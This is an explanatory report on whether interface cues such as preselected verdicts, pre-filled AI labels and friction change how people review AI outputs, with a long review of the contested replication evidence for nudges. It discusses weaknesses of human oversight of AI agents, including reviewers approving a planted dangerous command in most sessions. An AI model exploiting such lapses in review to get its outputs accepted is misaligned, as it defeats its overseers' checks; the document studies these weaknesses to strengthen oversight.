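# Nudging human reviewers of AI outputs: whether interface cues change their judgements, and whether oversight tools should use them

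## What is a nudge in a review interface, and what would it mean for one to work?

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Reviewers confirm labels for training data, check generated text for false statements, rule on automated alerts, and approve or refuse the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by running commands on a computer. They do nearly all of this on a screen, and some features of that screen have no bearing on whether the output is right, such as which button comes first, whether an answer is already selected, and how much typing a rejection takes. Behavioural scientists call such a feature a nudge if it predictably shifts what people choose while leaving every option open. A nudge on the review screen can help reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, or it can make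 them miss more without anyone noticing.

### Four review screens

Confirming a label is the simplest case. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. One screen stated that a company's indirect emissions for 2020 were 533, "according to the AI", showed the company's emissions table below, and asked whether the figure was correct. Workers chose "Correct" or "Incorrect", and in one version "Incorrect" came with a box for the right value. Researchers call a value that an AI proposes for a person to confirm or correct a pre-annotation. In this study, the researchers prepared the "AI" values by hand, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

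Checking a factual claim takes more work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, raters checked single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. They searched the web and marked each sentence "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" or "Doesn't require attribution". Some raters worked alone. Others also saw various combinations of material from a second AI system that had researched the same sentence: search results, quoted passages, its reasoning, its verdict, and a line such as "Model Confidence: low (65%)".

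Alerts are used in exam supervision, among other places. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) describes a tool for Duolingo English Test proctors, who watch recordings of each session afterwards. The tool plots where the test taker was looking, and when the proctor selects a region of the plot, it highlights the matching moments on the video timeline. Other alerts label particular moments with a suspicion, such as copy-typing, which the proctor then upholds or dismisses.

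The last screen is from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an arrangement in which the user must approve each step before the agent runs a command or changes a file. Users can also click "don't ask again". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check replaced these prompts from August 2026 in new sessions on the company's individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise.

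### Nudges and their neighbours

Thaler and Sunstein (2008), an economist and a legal scholar, gave the word "nudge" its present meaning in their book *Nudge*. It opens with an imaginary director of school catering who rearranges the food in the cafeterias without changing the menus and finds that consumption of many items rises or falls by as much as a quarter. They call such a person a choice architect. Choice architecture is the arrangement in which people make a choice, including its order, layout, wording and preselected options. A nudge is any aspect of that arrangement that predictably changes behaviour without ruling out an option or greatly changing people's economic incentives, and it must be "easy and cheap to avoid".

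Thaler and Sunstein's leading example is the default, the option that is already selected or takes effect unless the person changes it. Many people who buy a new phone, for example, keep the maker's settings. Researchers still dispute how large such effects are and how well they replicate. Nudging on screens is usually called digital nudging, and *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) lists preselected defaults and visual highlighting as typical forms. Thaler and Sunstein also hold that no design is neutral. This is plainly true of review tools, because the outputs have to appear in some order, and leaving an answer field empty is as much a design decision as filling it in advance.

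Rules, incentives, training and plain information also change what reviewers do, but they are not nudges. A rule removes an option. For example, Claude Code's automated check blocks any attempt to send secrets to an outside address. The emissions experiment included the other three. Half the workers had an incentive, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth. All of them received training, which consisted of three tutorial screens and two worked examples. They also had information at the bottom of each screen about what counts as a valid emissions figure.

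Information is the hardest of these to distinguish from a nudge. Sunstein later wrote that providing it is certainly a nudge. Hansen (2016) disagrees in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, using a test from Thaler and Sunstein's own book, which says that a nudge influences ordinary people but would not influence a perfectly rational chooser. New facts would influence both, so providing them is not a nudge by this test. On Hansen's account, a reminder is part information and part nudge, because its content is information but its timing and prominence act on people's limited memory.

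An AI's proposed answer also seems to mix information with a nudge. If the system is right nine times in ten, a rational reviewer would treat its answer as evidence and move somewhat towards it. The nudge is only the extra movement caused by how the answer is presented. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment that shows the difference. Workers assigned themes to quotes from community conversations, and they saw the same AI-generated labels in one of three ways: as a list headed "Suggested tags:", as a list headed "Suggested tags from AI:", or as highlights already in place on the answer form. Comparing the highlights with the first list comes close to isolating the nudge, while comparing either with a blank form measures the nudge and the information together.

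Forced steps and evidence requirements are borderline cases that no definition settles cleanly. Friction is a deliberate increase in the time or effort an action takes, such as a delay before the "Approve" button becomes active. Thaler and Sunstein allow a nudge to require mental effort, provided the effort is low. Hansen counts time and trouble as incentives, which would put much friction outside the definition. A step that nobody can skip, such as recording one's own answer before the AI's appears or attaching a source before approving, fails the requirement that a nudge be easy to avoid. It resembles a procedural rule, though it leaves both verdicts open. Such steps still belong in the discussion because a designer who wants closer checking will be choosing between them and nudges proper.

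### Which way a cue pushes, and whether anyone meant it to

Automation bias and anchoring explain why presentation might affect even a reviewer whose whole task is to check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, links it to the wish to save mental effort and to the difficulty of verification, with people more likely to trust a system unduly the harder it is to confirm that it is right. Anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is the pull of a first value or answer on a person's later estimate. It doesn't depend on trust in machines, because the first value can come from any source. When a reviewer keeps a wrong answer that was already on the form, either bias or both may have caused the error, and we can't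 tell which from the verdict alone.

Interface cues differ in the direction of their push, towards acceptance or towards scrutiny, and in whether somebody put them there for that purpose.

| | Towards acceptance | Towards scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | The AI's labels are already highlighted on the form | Repeated warnings that the AI's summary may mislead |
| Accidental | Rejecting an answer means typing a new one; accepting takes a click | A survey question about the AI's accuracy makes people look at it again |

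Schroeder and colleagues intended the highlighted labels as their strongest form of suggestion. Jain and colleagues hoped the warnings would make raters engage more critically with the assistant. An ordinary labelling tool would include the correction box because whoever commissioned the work needs the right value. Beck and colleagues varied the box at random and found that workers made fewer corrections when each one meant typing a number. Schroeder and colleagues used the survey question, which asked workers to rate the suggestions, only to learn what workers thought of them. The question may also have prompted a second look, though the experiment did not test that.

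Hansen would reserve the word "nudge" for deliberate attempts to influence people, arguing that responsibility depends on intent. Thaler and Sunstein's wording also covers accidental influences. This wider sense is more useful for review screens, since an error that slips through because of a careless layout does the same damage as one that slips through by design. It can be harder to tell from a screen which way a cue pushes reviewers' judgement than whether the cue was deliberate. The gaze plot saves proctors from watching hours of video by taking them straight to the evidence, but it also takes them straight to the moments that look worst for the test taker. Only testing could show which effect is larger.

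### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Any single verdict falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the AI's output was right and whether the reviewer accepted it.

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | Correct acceptance | Undercorrection |
| Reviewer rejects or changes | Overcorrection | Correct rejection |

Undercorrection means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and overcorrection means rejecting or changing one that is right. Beck and colleagues define the undercorrection rate as the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept, and the overcorrection rate as the share of right outputs that they reject. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct.

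The separate denominators matter most when errors are rare. Take 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and three imaginary reviewers:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected | Accuracy | Undercorrection rate | Overcorrection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects ten at random (on average) | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 82% | 90% | 10% |
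| Checks, and is sometimes too suspicious | 8 of 10 | 12 of 90 | 86% | 20% | 13% |

The reviewer who accepts everything has the best accuracy but is useless as a check, because the result would be the same without a reviewer. The one who actually checks scores four points lower. Whether catching eight errors justifies twelve false rejections depends on what the outputs are. It almost certainly does for commands that might delete a database, but perhaps not for routine labels. The random rejecter shows why rejections alone shouldn't be counted as vigilance. How well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones is separate from how readily they reject, and a cue may change either.

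A reviewer who accepts every output without checking will have an accuracy equal to the share of outputs that are correct, so the same strategy can score well on one set of outputs and badly on another. Beck and colleagues scored each worker on seven emissions tables, four of which contained a wrong value. A worker who clicked "Correct" every time would have scored 43%. In the DeepMind study, a rater who always copied the AI's verdict would have matched the answer key on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Judged by accuracy alone, that rater would have done better than the unaided raters, who averaged 75.1%.

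This can happen in real review operations. AI Engineer's (2026) conference page for a talk about exam proctors describes a test in which experienced reviewers were given sessions with no cheating, each with a fabricated alert attached, as ordinary work. The reviewers had consistently scored above 90% on their accuracy metrics, but they upheld half of the fabricated alerts. In a live session, undercorrection would have meant a false accusation, but these sessions were historical and nobody's result changed.

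An approval rate is no better a guide. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, which could mean that they weren't paying attention or that most of the commands were harmless. To find out, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, an undercorrection rate of about 86% that could be measured only by planting an error. The 13.6% figure covers only the "wrong" column of the table, so it doesn't show how often the same people would refuse a safe command.

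The table requires a known correct answer for each item, but several answers are plausible for the conversation themes that Schroeder and colleagues studied. It also has no cell for "Can't confidently assess", an option that Jain and colleagues offered their raters and then scored as an error. Romeo and Conti distinguish errors of commission, where people act on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because no alert came. The table leaves out errors of omission, such as when a proctor misses cheating because the software didn't flag it.

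A high undercorrection rate doesn't show that the interface caused reviewers to miss errors either, because people also miss errors unaided. Jain and colleagues therefore count over-reliance only where raters with the assistant do worse than raters without it on the sentences the assistant got wrong.

### Three things "work" can mean

A designer who reports that a cue works may mean only that it changes verdicts. This is the easiest claim to test, because researchers can randomly assign reviewers to see the cue or not and Count how many outputs each group accepts, without knowing which outputs are correct. Most of the general evidence on nudges supports only this kind of claim, because studies of pension enrolment or cafeteria food measure what people choose.

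Testing whether the cue makes verdicts more accurate requires the answer key and both error rates, because a cue can change verdicts without improving their accuracy. The correction box clearly changed verdicts. Workers corrected less, accepted more wrong values and threw out fewer right ones, and the two changes in error largely offset each other. In the raw comparison, accuracy was 68% with the box and 66% without it, but there was no reliable difference once Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took.

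Whether using the cue is acceptable is a separate question, which error rates can't settle. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges that leave people better off by their own judgement. That defence fits reviewers awkwardly, because they check on someone else's behalf, and any benefit goes to whoever relies on the verdict. Some of those people want the right answer, however the reviewer reached it. Others want an independent person's opinion of the AI's output, and a cue would make that opinion less independent even if it steered reviewers towards the correct verdict.

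## How well have nudges and default effects held up in replication?

Researchers have run many more experiments on nudges in cafeterias, pension plans and vaccination campaigns than on review screens, so designers have to start with that broader evidence when judging whether a cue will change reviewers' verdicts. The evidence is mixed. When other researchers repeated experiments with more people, some effects reappeared, though often smaller, and others disappeared. Statisticians also disagree about how much of the published literature to believe, and their estimates of the average effect of a nudge range from moderate to zero using the same data.

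### One average and its corrections

A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens, Herberz and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* statistically pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. At d = 0.43, the average person who received a nudge would rank above about 67% of the people who didn't. The spread of results suggested that about 15% of interventions may backfire, according to *how well do nudges work*, a summary on the website BehavioralEconomics.com.

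Publication bias could have inflated the average. It arises when journals publish some results more readily than others, or when researchers don't write up experiments that found nothing. Mertens and colleagues saw signs of it in their data. They kept 0.43 as their headline figure, but estimated that the average would fall to 0.31 if the bias was moderate and to 0.08 if it was severe.

Two teams replied in the same journal later that year. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) averaged several correction models, giving most weight to those that predicted the data best. The average estimated effect was 0.04, or 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three corrections and got estimates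 of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

Maier and colleagues also broke the results down by type of nudge:

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d, all estimates | Corrected d, most precise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (such as making facts more visible) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure (such as defaults) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance (such as reminders) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All types | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

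For information nudges, the data supported an average effect of zero about 34 times more strongly than a nonzero average. For structural nudges, the full set of estimates was inconclusive, but the most precise estimates favoured a real effect by about three to one. A preselected verdict on a review screen is a structural nudge, while a line reminding reviewers that the AI makes mistakes is closer to the other two types. Szaszi and colleagues warn against expecting large and consistent effects, but name defaults as one of the few exceptions.

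### How a selection model infers missing studies

The corrected averages depend on estimating how many experiments went unpublished. Suppose, for example, that 100 teams test the same cue, whose true effect is d = 0.20. All the experiments are the same size, with a standard error of 0.20, meaning that chance typically throws an estimate off by about that much. Dividing each estimate by its standard error gives a z-score, and researchers conventionally call a positive result statistically significant if its z-score is above 1.96. The 100 z-scores form a bell curve around 1. Suppose also that journals publish all the significant results and one in ten of the others.

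| z-score | Experiments run | Experiments published |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 16 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 34 | 3 |
| 1 to 1.96 | 33 | 3 |
| 1.96 to 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Above 3 | 2 | 2 |

The 25 published experiments have an average effect of about 0.38, nearly double the true one. An analyst who sees only the published column can still estimate the true effect from the 17 significant results, because selection hasn't removed any of them. Of these, 15 fall in the lower band and 2 in the higher one, which fits a true effect of about 0.20. The split would be about 16 to 1 if the true effect were zero, and about 12 to 5 if it were 0.40, because the whole curve would sit further to the right.

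A bell curve centred there, with 17 results above 1.96, should have about 83 below that value, but the journals contain only 8. The analyst concludes that about 75 experiments are missing, and that a non-significant result is roughly a tenth as likely to be published as a significant one. With the missing experiments included, the average is 0.20.

Real selection models do all this in one step, by finding the true average, the spread of true effects and the publication rates that together make the published results most likely. With 17 significant results, these estimates would be very uncertain, because moving a single study from one band to the other changes them a good deal. True effects also differ between real studies, so the analyst has to assume a shape for their distribution, usually another bell curve. Much of the later argument about nudges is over that assumption.

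Maier and colleagues' method also includes models that compare effect sizes in small and large studies. A small experiment needs a large estimate to reach significance, so if the small published studies show bigger effects than the large ones, selection may be the reason. These models extrapolate from that pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

### Can one average cover unlike nudges?

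In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) objected to both the original average and the corrected ones. They looked up the studies behind the largest and smallest effects in two categories. The smallest effect for a reminder came from Denmark, where 4 of 37 students chose a vegetarian meal labelled "dish of the day" and 7 of 47 chose it without the label. The largest came from a trial of bedtime text messages with 46 teenagers. The messages had no significant effect on the whole group, but the meta-analysis included only the result for the 20 non-Hispanic white participants, d = 1.18. The largest effect among food nudges, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when the staff served them larger portions. Barbara Rolls, who co-wrote the pasta study, told the bloggers that it did not involve a nudge.

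Simmons and colleagues argue that the average of such a collection should not be used to forecast the effect of a particular nudge, because the forecast should depend on what the nudge is, which behaviour it targets and where. They also find a true average of zero implausible, because defaults plainly change behaviour in some settings, and other nudges would have to backfire badly enough to cancel that out. For some cues, selection might even make the estimated effect too low, since researchers may not bother to test an effect that everyone already expects.

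Maier and colleagues replied in *Rejoinder*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. They agreed that the nudges were very different, pointed out that Mertens and colleagues had done the pooling, and said that with hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title. But they defended the average as a guard against noisy results. A result from 20 teenagers is not enough reason to expect an effect of d = 1.18 from bedtime messages. A better estimate lies between that result and the average for similar nudges, and should be closer to the average when the result is noisier. Their calculation reduced the estimate for bedtime messages to 0.07. They also estimated that, after correction, only 21.5% of the effects in the academic literature are larger than 0.3.

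This is good advice for bedtime messages if they are similar to the other reminders, but it would be poor advice for a pre-ticked box if the comparison group were mostly posters and leaflets. The two sides disagree mainly about which past nudges resemble the one being considered, and even with a statistical model, somebody has to judge what counts as similar.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reopened the question in September 2026 with *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, on the blog Replication Index. He noticed that 91% of the observed effects are positive, whereas a bell curve centred near zero implies that about half of all true effects are negative. Under the models, the gap arises because researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. Schimmack offers another explanation that fits the same data equally well, in which most nudges have a small positive effect, a few have a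 large one, and hardly any backfire. On that view, the near-zero average comes from assuming a symmetrical curve.

He then averaged only the positive true effects and got 0.44 from the selection model and 0.26 from Maier and colleagues' method. These figures are less encouraging than they look, because a designer doesn't know in advance whether a new cue's effect will be positive. Even if true effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, close to the spread he found for the selection model, the positive ones would average 0.40. His estimate that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat of the experiment is more useful, and the method behind it doesn't assume a bell curve. He adds that real replications are rarely exact and may do worse.

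What researchers do before submitting a paper can also distort published results. In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) studied p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant. They distinguish repeating a whole experiment until it works from making small changes, such as dropping an outlier or redrawing a category. Small changes turn near misses into results just above the significance threshold of 1.96. In the invented example, five extra results of this kind would change the split from 15:2 to 20:2, and a simple selection model would then estimate the true effect at about 0.12 instead of 0.20.

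Cai and colleagues avoid this by estimating true effects from results too strong to have become significant through small adjustments. For 328 published studies from the nudge data, their corrected average is 0.171, with a standard error of 0.130, so it isn't reliably different from zero. They estimate that journals publish null and negative results at 8.3% of the rate for significant positive ones. P-hacking seems to have made the published average more accurate. If journals published only significant results and there were no p-hacking, many of the published estimates would be large by luck. Results that p-hacking pushes just past the threshold for significance are smaller, so they lower the average, in this case from a hypothetical 0.96 to the observed 0.53. Like the earlier corrections, these figures assume that true effects follow a bell curve.

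Even when a meta-analysis is restricted to one subject, its result can still depend on how it corrects for publication bias. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates of whether nudges, information, appeals and similar measures make people act in more climate-friendly ways. The uncorrected average was small, about 0.09 in the desired direction. After correction it was zero, and the data favoured zero over a nonzero average by more than 60 to 1. That result depends almost entirely on the models that compare small studies with large ones. With selection models alone, the evidence was inconclusive. The 11 estimates for nudges in the narrow sense slightly favoured a real effect of about 0.17, but that is too few estimates for a firm conclusion.

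### Trials without a file drawer

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained a complete record of trials from two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services. One works with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. Both units log every trial whatever the result, so this record needs no correction for missing studies. Most of the trials had never appeared in any paper. DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 of them, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals.

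| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges tested | 74 | 243 |
| Share of the control group that took the desired action | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |

The government nudges had an average effect clearly above zero, but about a sixth of the published one. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. According to their 2020 working paper, academic studies more often involved contact in person or a redesign of the choice, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails, such as one urging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. The comparison also leaves out defaults, because the government teams had changed a default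 in only one eligible trial. The government average of 1.4 points is therefore a fair guide to the effect of rewording a message, but may be too low for a preselected answer.

People who know the published literature expect larger effects than this. DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and practitioners to predict the results of the government trials, and the median forecast was 4 points. Nudge practitioners were much closer, with a median of 1.95. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analysed the same forecasts and found that a rule predicting no effect for every nudge would have had a smaller average squared error than the experts. The same rule would also have had a smaller error than the forecasts for 53 nudges to make gym members exercise more. Forecasters expected the average nudge to add 2.5 visits a week, and it added about one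 visit every six weeks. Text messages encouraging flu vaccination came closest to expectations, with a forecast of 4.5 extra vaccinations per hundred people and a result of 2.1.

Bowen found that even forecasters who had run more than five trials overestimated the effects of the government nudges, by 2.2 points on average. This seems to conflict with DellaVigna and Linos's finding that practitioners forecast accurately, but the two analyses group the experts differently, and a few very high guesses raise an average more than a median. A team planning a review tool should expect to overestimate the effect of a new cue.

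### Defaults: one success and one failure

Defaults have a better reputation than other nudges, largely because of a few striking cases. When a large American company began enrolling employees in its pension plan automatically, participation rose from 37% to 86%. But few experiments on defaults combined a large sample with preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan of analysis before collecting data. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) did both in *Defaults versus framing*, which repeated two well-known studies with 1,920 American online workers.

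In the better-known of the two studies, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people to imagine moving to a new state and registering their status as an organ donor. When donation was the default, 82% agreed to donate, compared with 42% when they had to opt in. Chandrashekar and colleagues found the effect again, but the gap was 11 percentage points instead of 40, with 73.5% agreeing when "Yes" was preselected and 62.5% when "No" was. When nothing was preselected, 69.7% agreed, so most of the gap came from the preselected "No" lowering agreement.

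Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked 235 people whether they wanted to hear about future health surveys. Preselecting an answer had a large effect on consent, but the wording of the question had no reliable effect. Chandrashekar and colleagues found the reverse. Consent was 60.5% when people had to opt out and 61.1% when they had to opt in. Wording had a large effect. When the question read "Notify me about more health surveys", 91.7% consented, but only 28.9% did when it read "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" and consent meant answering "No".

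Because the wording was randomly assigned, the two groups must have wanted much the same thing. Yet 92% of one group answered "Yes" to being notified, and 71% of the other answered "Yes" to not being notified. Many in the second group had probably missed the word "NOT". When the researchers asked about receiving information on organ donation instead, most people answered "No" whichever wording they saw. Reviewers could similarly misread a screen that asks "Is this output wrong?", particularly if they have just answered fifty questions that asked whether an output was right.

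The question about organ-donation information also tested defaults, and the result is hard to classify. Consent was 50.2% when people had to opt out and 37.3% when they had to opt in. Chandrashekar and colleagues count this as a default effect in their results section but as a failure in their abstract, and a simpler version of the analysis shows no reliable difference. They conclude that default effects depend on framing and context.

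A default may change a choice without changing what happens afterwards. In *Defaults are not a panacea*, Kalkstein, De Lima and colleagues (2022) studied 32,508 American high school students who could register online for an end-of-year exam. Preselecting "Confirm registration" led more of them to register but had no significant effect on how many took the exam. Months passed between registration and the exam, and teachers and coordinators discussed the decision again with students before the exam orders became final. When a reviewer of AI outputs clicks "Correct", the label often enters the dataset or the command runs without a second check. That makes review more like pension enrolment, where the choice at the default settled the outcome.

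### Why people stay with a default

Researchers usually offer three explanations for default effects: changing the default takes effort, people read it as a recommendation, and it becomes their reference point for judging the alternatives. Most of the classic experiments concern preferences, such as whether to become an organ donor, where no answer is incorrect. The explanations don't apply equally well to reviewers of AI outputs, whose questions usually have a correct answer.

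The effort explanation for default effects applies fully to reviewing AI outputs. In the organ-donation experiment, changing the default took one click. On a review screen, the reviewer also has to find out that a filled-in answer is wrong before overturning it, which takes more effort than the click. The harder the output is to verify, the more work a reviewer saves by leaving the default alone.

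A default can also act as a recommendation when people review AI outputs, but the recommendation means something different. A person registering as a donor may take the default as a hint about what the state, or most other people, would prefer. For a factual question, the default is evidence about the answer, and the weight it deserves depends on how accurate its source has been. Following it can be reasonable, but a preselected button looks the same whether the AI is right 99% of the time or 60%, or the designer happened to list that option first.

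The reference-point explanation fits review least well. It rests on loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Someone with a legal right under an insurance policy might mind giving it up more than they would have valued acquiring it, but a reviewer doesn't own the answer "Correct" and gives up nothing by changing it. A similar preference for the default could arise if reviewers had to justify every override to a manager but never an acceptance, since accepting would then be safer. A filled-in number can also pull an estimate towards it through anchoring, even if the reviewer has no attachment to the number.

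An experiment could separate these explanations by telling reviewers that a coin toss chose the preselected verdict, so the default no longer implied a recommendation, and by requiring the same number of clicks for either verdict. The second change would remove part of the effort, though not the work of checking. If reviewers still favoured the default after both changes, the likely reason would be anchoring, a reference point or reluctance to check.

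*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the nudged option, but not on whether they are told about the nudge. Reviewers may have no stake in whether a given output is right, but they may well want to finish the queue, and a default that lets them do so pushes them toward something they already want.

### The hard-to-read font

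Some advice about nudging is still given even though the evidence for it has not held up. In 2007, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. One asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people are tempted to say ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Students who read the problems in a faint, awkward font solved an average of 2.45 of the three, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in a normal font. Alter and colleagues suggested that people mistake difficulty in reading for difficulty in the problem, and so think harder.

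Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Among more than 7,300 people, those with the normal font solved 1.43 problems on average and those with the awkward font 1.42. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit from the awkward font. The whole effect came from one problem, which 16 of 20 students solved in the awkward font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved that problem. If the 20 students with the normal font had done as well, the original difference wouldn't have been significant.

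Meyer and colleagues tested whether hard-to-read fonts help only people able enough to benefit from thinking longer, as defenders of the effect had proposed. They used intelligence-test items, university entrance scores and a group of people who could solve all three problems when given hints, and found no benefit in any of these checks. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit at any level of numeracy. Meyer and colleagues had thought such fonts might still help memory, but Taylor, Sanson and colleagues, in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, later found no memory benefit from the hard-to-read font Sans Forgetica.

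Ten years after the pooled replications found no effect, a *Harvard Business Review* article recommended the idea for AI review. The article, quoted in Collins's *The study that just won't die* (2025), asks readers to imagine building an AI transcription tool. It says that adding some friction, such as a harder-to-read font, "actually helps people scrutinize the text more closely" and so find errors. The article appears to be De Cremer, Schweitzer and colleagues' *How behavioral science can improve the return on AI investments* (2025). Collins followed its link to a review by Alter and Oppenheimer, and from there to the experiment with 40 students.

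The replications remove the reason for believing the advice, but they don't prove it wrong, because proofreading a transcript is a different task from solving a puzzle. An awkward font might equally well hide errors, since a reader who struggles to make out a word is less likely to notice that it is the wrong one. In the replications that timed people, the awkward font lengthened the test from about 50 seconds to 53 with no gain in correct answers, so a designer who measured only time might have counted the font as a success.

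### What this predicts for a review screen

The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size. Preselecting a verdict will probably make reviewers more likely to accept it, and the organ-donation replication suggests a first guess of around ten percentage points rather than forty. The effect could differ for pre-filled AI labels, which also carry an explicit recommendation. A reworded instruction or a reminder to be careful can reasonably be expected to shift judgements by one or two points, and may well have no effect.

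Nudges that change the effort a choice requires look more promising than those that change the message. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect of d = 0.52 for interventions that alter effort, against 0.20 for those aimed at attention or memory. Adding friction had about as much effect as removing it (0.26 and 0.29), which gives some reason to test forced steps in review tools. The results varied too much between studies for any of these averages to serve as a forecast, and the complaints about pooling different kinds of nudges apply here too.

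Clinicians are more like AI reviewers than cafeteria customers are, because they make decisions for other people at work. *Nudge strategies to improve healthcare providers' implementation of evidence-based guidelines* reviewed 42 trials and found that 49 of 57 outcomes moved in the intended direction. This is encouraging, but counting outcomes by direction gives a barely detectable shift the same weight as a large one.

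Small effects also require large trials to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the 8.7-point effect from the academic journals, a trial would need about 430 people in each group. For the 1.4-point effect from the nudge units, it would need about 12,000. Review teams are rarely that large. They can collect many verdicts from each person, but verdicts from the same reviewer tend to be similar, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand from different people would. Missed errors are even harder to study. If one output in ten is wrong, each group would have to review 120,000 outputs to have 12,000 chances to miss an error, unless the experimenters planted errors.

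## What happens when the AI's answer is already filled in?

Survey organisations had people check filled-in answers long before AI systems supplied them. When a respondent describes a job in their own words, one coder assigns the description an occupation number and a second coder checks it. Survey researchers call this dependent verification if the second coder can see the first one's answer. In independent verification, the second coder works from the description alone, and someone then compares the two answers.

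Dependent verification finds only some of the errors. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) reported that the checking coders in their own experiments missed at least half of them. They also reported that fieldworkers updating lists of housing units, from which surveys draw their samples, added only 81% of the missing units. *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing* describes an experiment in which people given a list to update tended not to add missing homes or delete ones that didn't belong. Independent verification reduces the problem, but it costs more and is harder to run, and the people doing it also make mistakes.

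A reviewer who sees a pre-annotation is in the same position as the second coder. Trust in machines can't explain these older results, because the first answer came from another person. But people also miss errors when they work unaided, so measuring the effect of a filled-in answer requires a comparison group that never sees one.

### Two hundred quotes, with and without suggestions

Schroeder and colleagues compared a group that saw no AI suggestions with groups that saw them as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as highlights on the answer form. The suggestions came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers recruited 410 online workers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers labelled 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing among 20 labels, such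 as "Family & Friends" for an influence on a health decision. Five workers labelled each quote in each condition, and a label normally counted if at least three of them chose it.

The main measure was overlap, meaning the share of GPT-4's labels for a quote that the workers also gave it. Schroeder and colleagues calculated it for three levels of agreement among the workers:

| Workers who had to choose the label | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with suggestions, across the three formats |
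|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Seeing the suggestions roughly doubled the overlap at the usual majority threshold and increased it by a larger proportion at stricter thresholds. Suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, had a weaker effect on the same quotes, with 65% overlap at the majority threshold.

Some of this increase may have been an improvement. Someone keeping 20 labels in mind will overlook a few, and a suggestion can remind them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what people's remarks reveal about them, found several cases where a model correctly applied a label that annotators had missed. One was the Italian remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which should have received the label "vegetarian". Even so, *WhoSaidIt* shows annotators the model's labels only after they have recorded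 their own, and cites Schroeder and colleagues' work as a reason.

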